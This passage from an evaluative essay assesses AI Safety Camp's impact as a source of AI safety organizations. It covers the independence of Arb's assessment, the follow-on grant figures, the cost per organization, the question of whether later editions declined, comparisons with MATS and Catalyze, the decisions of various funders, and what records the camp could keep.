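Arb, which assessed what the camp achieves, may itself owe its existence to the camp. Ellen traces three organizations to camp conversations, and Arb is one of them. The camp's organizers commissioned the assessment and paid Arb $10,000 for it. Yagudin, who co-wrote it, and Leech are both alumni with friends in the community, which Arb disclosed in a note it added later. They, along with Linsefors and Ellen, had the chance to comment before publication. The assessment presents Leech as a representative example of the researchers the camp produced.

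Thomas Kwa, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, objected that the assessment was not independent. He also criticized it for counting alumni, arguing that a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, so an evaluator should add up the value of alumni's research instead. Similarly, one organization like Apollo may matter more than several small groups that soon close. Bushnaq agreed with both criticisms but wondered who else would have commissioned such a study.

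Ellen called the concern about independence valid. Ellen said the organizers had asked for neutral research, and that Leech had deliberately stood back and given the main role to Holton, who had no connection with the camp. Ellen still advised readers to take the result "with a grain of salt". Holton wrote that he had expected almost everyone to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many had really changed course. The conflict of interest is a reason to check his judgments about the eight people, which an outsider could do from public records. The survey's small size has less to do with the conflict, since it would limit any evaluator.

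Linsefors said she was unsure how far the camp's most successful alumni would have succeeded without it. She had specifically asked Arb to interview them and said their answers would appear in a second report. That report would have been the most informative part of the study about founders, but nearly three years later it does not seem to have been published.

Other programs have no better evidence. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an external assessment and published it in full. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, recommends following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, because they should closely resemble those who narrowly got in. She also recommends asking whether someone equally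 good would have filled the same role. For AI Standards Lab, that means asking who else would have worked on the European standards.

Her method would need some adapting for the camp, where each project lead chooses a team and there is no common score with a cutoff. Founders are also rare. Ellen's list has at least sixteen among roughly 400 participants, or about 4%. At that rate, the 192 people accepted for AISC10 would include about eight future founders, and if the rate were half as high among the 230 or so rejected applicants, they would include about five. A gap of three could easily be due to chance, so an evaluator would have to combine several editions and wait some years for the results.

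The organizers could get some evidence sooner by checking whether the projects they reject go ahead without the camp. Kralisch rejected 12 of 31 proposals for AISC11, and checking those would not take long. The rejected proposals were presumably weaker on average, so the comparison would somewhat overstate the camp's effect. But if several of them found teams and funding elsewhere, the third premise would look doubtful for the accepted proposals too.

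## What founded organizations say about a camp's worth

Even if the camp caused some organizations to exist, a donor still needs to know how often that happens, what it costs and whether the organizations do any good.

The first nine editions had about 100 teams. Ellen lists 11 projects from those editions that later received outside grants, about one for every nine teams. Only one team has a documented path to an organization on the list of ten.

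The follow-on grants add up to $1,378,000, which Ellen rounds to $1.4 million. A few projects received most of it.

| Camp project | Edition | Follow-on grants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI | AISC8 | $594,000 | 43% |
| AGI Inherent Non-Safety | AISC7 | $305,000 | 22% |
| Modeling Cooperation | AISC3 | $240,000 | 17% |
| Modularity | AISC6 | $125,000 | 9% |
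| Seven others together | AISC1 to AISC9 | $114,000 | 8% |

The largest sum went to the project that became AI Standards Lab, which says it started with a pilot that Koen Holtman led at the camp in March 2023. The $305,000 almost certainly went to Ellen's project, and because Ellen is an organizer, it is weak evidence of what the camp does for outsiders who arrive with an idea but no contacts. The other nine projects received $479,000 in total.

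The list may be incomplete. Ellen added Modularity's grant only after Lucius Bushnaq noticed it was missing, and Bushnaq mentioned later grants for related work. More than half of the listed money, $715,000, came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the total depends heavily on the judgment of one fund's evaluators.

A follow-on grant is a good sign, because somebody outside the team thought the work was worth funding. But it is also a cost, because some of the $1.4 million would probably have gone to other safety projects, so the camp did not add that full amount to AI safety funding.

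### A rough price per organization

Holton and Yagudin assumed that the camp costs $60,000 to $300,000 a year. At that rate, nine yearly editions would cost $540,000 to $2.7 million. That is $180,000 to $900,000 for each of the three organizations that Ellen traces to camp conversations, or $54,000 to $270,000 for each of the ten organizations overall. If only AI Standards Lab counts, the cost per organization is the full total.

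The range is what the organizers proposed to spend, so none of these figures is a measured cost. Their actual income varied widely. In 2021 the camp received $85,000 from the LTFF and $35,000 from another funder. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had reached the camp through grants, the organizers froze $255,000 in case creditors claimed it back. They then ran AISC9 as volunteers, with $99,000 that they could spend only on participants' stipends.

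The estimate also leaves out participants' time. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an independent alignment researcher who interviewed participants and mentors describes the camp as about a hundred hours of work. If each of roughly 400 participants worked that long, they put in 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. Holton and Yagudin estimate that funding an AI safety researcher through grants costs $80,000 a year. At that rate, the participants' time would be worth $1.6 million, although newcomers would usually earn less and were learning as they worked.

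The same budget also pays for training, so the estimates of $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher and $180,000 or more per organization describe the same spending. Any organizations are a bonus if the training is worth its cost, but they have to justify the whole budget if the training is worth little.

Even so, a donor can use the figures as a rough test. At $80,000 a year, $180,000 would fund a researcher for a little over two years, and $900,000 for just over eleven. A small organization that does useful work for several years could meet either threshold if the camp deserved all the credit. If the camp deserved only a quarter of the credit, as in the hypothetical example above, the organization would have to produce the equivalent of nine to 45 years of a researcher's work. It would also have to justify later funders' money.

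### Betting on rare successes

Ariel Gil calls the camp's approach "hits based", meaning that a few successes make up for many failures. By this reasoning, a donor shouldn't mind that about 89 of the 100 teams have no follow-on grant on Ellen's list, because one team that improves a European safety standard could be worth more than everything the camp has spent.

That could be true of AI Standards Lab, but only if the lab's work is very valuable and much of it depended on the camp. Gil's estimate of at least a year's delay supports the second condition. Holtman's role makes it less certain, because he was a standards expert who led the pilot from the start and might have found collaborators elsewhere. Because so much of the camp's value would come from this one project, deciding whether Holtman needed the camp could change a donor's view of the whole program.

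*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* argues that a short program with a fixed end favors projects that will reliably produce something in time, and discourages the floundering that conceptual research often needs. Participants told the interviewer that they had not been especially ambitious and wanted to finish something they could be proud of. A program that relies on rare successes should encourage riskier projects.

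The interviews took place before the camp adopted its current format. Leads now arrive with plans, and some return with the same research agenda in later editions, so a project no longer has to fit into three months. This answers part of the objection, at least for leads who return.

### Whether later editions are as good

Most of the alumni founders on Ellen's list attended years ago, and the camp has changed since. Oliver Habryka thought the later research leads were weaker, but he was still happy with the LTFF's early grants to the camp. For the edition he assessed, he considered funding only the teams that excited him, but found too few and recommended against a grant.

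Linda Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, so she wasn't surprised that someone would dislike most of the list, and she expected people to disagree about which projects were good. She suspected that the new format had led Habryka to judge the camp more by its projects. She also pointed out that he had turned against funding the camp just as money for AI safety became scarce. Bushnaq had looked only briefly at the AISC9 projects but thought they were no worse on average than the AISC6 projects, which surprised him because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones.

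The follow-on grants are too narrow a basis for judging AISC7 to AISC9. Projects from those three editions received two-thirds of the money, which at first seems to support Linsefors and Bushnaq, but all except $20,000 of that share went to AI Standards Lab and the organizer's project. More recent projects have also had less time to raise money.

Habryka recalled assessing an edition in 2023. If that was AISC8, the edition that produced AI Standards Lab, then an edition can disappoint an experienced evaluator overall and still contain the camp's best-funded project. The team's success doesn't prove him wrong, because he may have counted that team among the few he liked.

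In early 2024, Thomas Kwa looked for signs of decline in the camp's publications and noted that all but two of the papers the organizers listed dated from 2021 or before. He described one of the two as published in a second-tier journal, and the other had appeared at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He thought this was a poor rate for a program that had recently had 52 participants in one edition.

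Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly dropped. Linsefors, who ranks learning above results, pointed out that alumni such as Marius Hobbhahn went on to publish many papers that are not on the list. Ellen said that the organizers do not aim for prestigious venues and treat papers as a "sanity check". By Ellen's standard, a relative fall in papers, grants and jobs from later editions would be worrying.

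Publication is also slow. A reinforcement learning project from the first camp, in 2018, led to a paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2021. AISC9, which was just starting when Kwa wrote, has since produced research on protecting language models against harmful retraining. Ellen has added one of its papers to the list. For AISC10, AI Safety Camp (2025) reports published papers, grants for further research and moves into full-time safety work. These are the organizers' own accounts, but they make it harder to argue that the camp has stopped producing anything.

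Paper counts would also leave out most of AI Standards Lab's work, because contributions to technical standards seldom appear at machine learning conferences. A good paper by a team that then disbanded would not show up in a count of organizations.

### Disagreement over which organizations do good

One of the ten organizations is Stop AI, which protests against the development of advanced AI. A donor who thinks that development must stop may consider it the most valuable of the ten. Austin Chen gave $1,000 to the AISC11 appeal but hesitated to give much more, partly because he disliked the polarization he associates with campaigns to stop or pause AI. He added that, if forced to choose a side, he might prefer advanced AI to arrive sooner. For a donor with that view, helping to start Stop AI could count against the camp.

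Linsefors supports the camp's stop-or-pause projects because she doubts anyone will solve alignment in time, but she also wants technical research to continue. Ellen worries more about technical projects that make AI companies look safe without making them safe. Ellen told Chen that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this "would be a reason not to donate to us".

The organizers' list of alumni positions includes a job at OpenAI, and a note below the list calls such positions "net negative". Readers who measure the camp's success by adding up jobs and foundings are therefore including at least one job that the organizers would subtract.

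Holton and Yagudin avoided this problem by explicitly assuming that more AI safety research is good and that the camp does no harm to participants or the field. Many donors will accept both assumptions. But an evaluator who wants to value organizations as well as count researchers must decide what each organization's work is worth, and reasonable donors will disagree even about whether some of it helps.

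### Comparison with MATS and Catalyze

*Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* attributes about 35% of the camp's value to letting people test whether research suits them, 30% to giving them something to show employers, and 15% to the research itself. These figures are the interviewer's rough impressions from a small sample. They suggest that most participants do not come to start an organization, so a low founding rate is not in itself a failure.

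MATS works with people who are further along. In a comment under Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Ryan Kidd said MATS mainly tries to speed up promising researchers, with less emphasis on bringing new people into the field. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants at the time, while project leads for AISC10 accepted about 46%. Hobbhahn, who got more out of MATS, guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. If he is roughly right, the camp could be the better use of a small donation even if it produced far fewer founders than MATS.

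Catalyze is closer to a typical incubator. In the winter of 2024/25, it ran a pilot program in London for founders of AI safety organizations, with mentors and a network of people willing to provide early funding. Eleven organizations took part, one more than AI Safety Camp lists for nine editions. However, people joined Catalyze to build an organization, and some had already started. The founder of TamperSec, which makes secure enclosures for AI hardware, had been working on it full-time since September 2024 with support from several other funders and programs. The same questions about what the program caused therefore apply to both Catalyze and the camp.

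Live Theory is developing a new research method for AI safety, and Aintelope simulates brain-like mechanisms. The camp welcomes unconventional projects like these, but neither Catalyze's profiles nor Ellen's list of follow-on grants connects either one to the camp, so it remains unconfirmed that they began there.

Another company in the pilot has a clearer link to the camp. Its founder, Jacques Thibodeau, was on an AISC6 team that studied how language models could help alignment researchers. Nearly three years later, Thibodeau was building AI agents to automate alignment research. The camp may have helped Thibodeau find this subject, but the link is weaker than AI Standards Lab's because the company has not said that it continues the team's project.

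Organizations that already exist can also come to the camp. Groundless (2025) advertised three projects for AISC11, including one on the limits of current methods for looking inside AI models. The camp can be very useful to such a group if it needs collaborators, but the camp did not found it.

### What funders decided

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) funded the camp before later turning it down. Its *May 2021* (2021) lists $85,000 for an edition in which applicants could test their fit for safety research. The same round included $3,273 for David Reber to study cautious AI agents. This is apparently the small follow-on grant that Ellen lists for an AISC5 team. The camp lost LTFF funding after Habryka's assessment. EA Funds has since announced that the LTFF is closing and that a new Transformative AI Fund will support work on AI.

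Open Philanthropy also declined to fund the camp. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, Ellen said the organizers had sent it a short application in early 2023 to replace the frozen FTX money, but had not applied to its regular programs because the camp did not fit them. Ellen added that publicly criticizing Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped.

A former participant later suggested that funding the camp would be politically impossible for Open Philanthropy because of Ellen's public positions. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team, who had evaluated the camp, replied that the leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in the refusal, but gave no other reason for it. The team head added that the team was unlikely to give protests alone much weight when judging a training program.

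Yet Open Philanthropy did back AI Standards Lab, through the Good Ventures grant. A funder can wait until a volunteer project has shown results and then fund only that project. This avoids paying for teams that fail, but it works only if somebody else pays for the first attempts. One reason Chen gave for his donation was that he wanted to reward people who had done good work in the past.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported both the camp and its offshoots. Before AISC10, it gave the camp $30,000 in early grants but no main grant, telling the organizers that about 100 projects were competing for its money. In 2025, it recommended $200,000 for the camp, $289,000 for MATS and $74,000 for Catalyze. Its evaluators estimate what additional money would achieve, so the amounts do not rank the three programs by overall value.

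The fund recommended $200,000 for the camp but offered $110,000 of it only as a match for other people's donations. While raising money for AISC12, AI Safety Camp told donors that $90,000 of the match was still available until 31 March 2026. In another version of the appeal, it gave the remaining amount as $50,000. The camp may therefore have received less than the full $200,000.

Some donors object to the camp's leadership. Habryka has said his main reason for not supporting the camp is how Ellen argues about AI, and others dislike Ellen's activism. Linsefors replies that Ellen has not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that the camp has survived because Ellen stayed while other organizers came and went. Ellen has resisted raising money separately for technical and stop-or-pause work, partly because it could divide the organizers and leave them with unequal pay.

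### What a camp should record

Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. For each organization it wants to mention, a camp could keep a short public entry with the following details:

- The link to the camp: whether the organization continued a project, brought together people who met there, or simply has a founder who attended. The entry should name the people and the edition.
- The date when the founders began work and the date when they attended, so that nobody mistakes an existing group for an offshoot.
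- Whether the organization is still active after one, three and five years, and why it closed if it did. AI Safety Support still appears on Ellen's list without any mention of its closure.
- What each founder thinks would have happened without the camp, including the likely delay in months. The best time to ask is soon after the founding, and not during a fundraiser.
- Which other programs the founders attended, and what they gained from each. For Apollo Research and Leap Labs, this would show donors where MATS also claims credit.

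The camp should also publish what it spent on each edition, including stipends and unpaid organizing time. It has run nine or ten editions, so filling in the entries would mean contacting fewer than twenty known founders.
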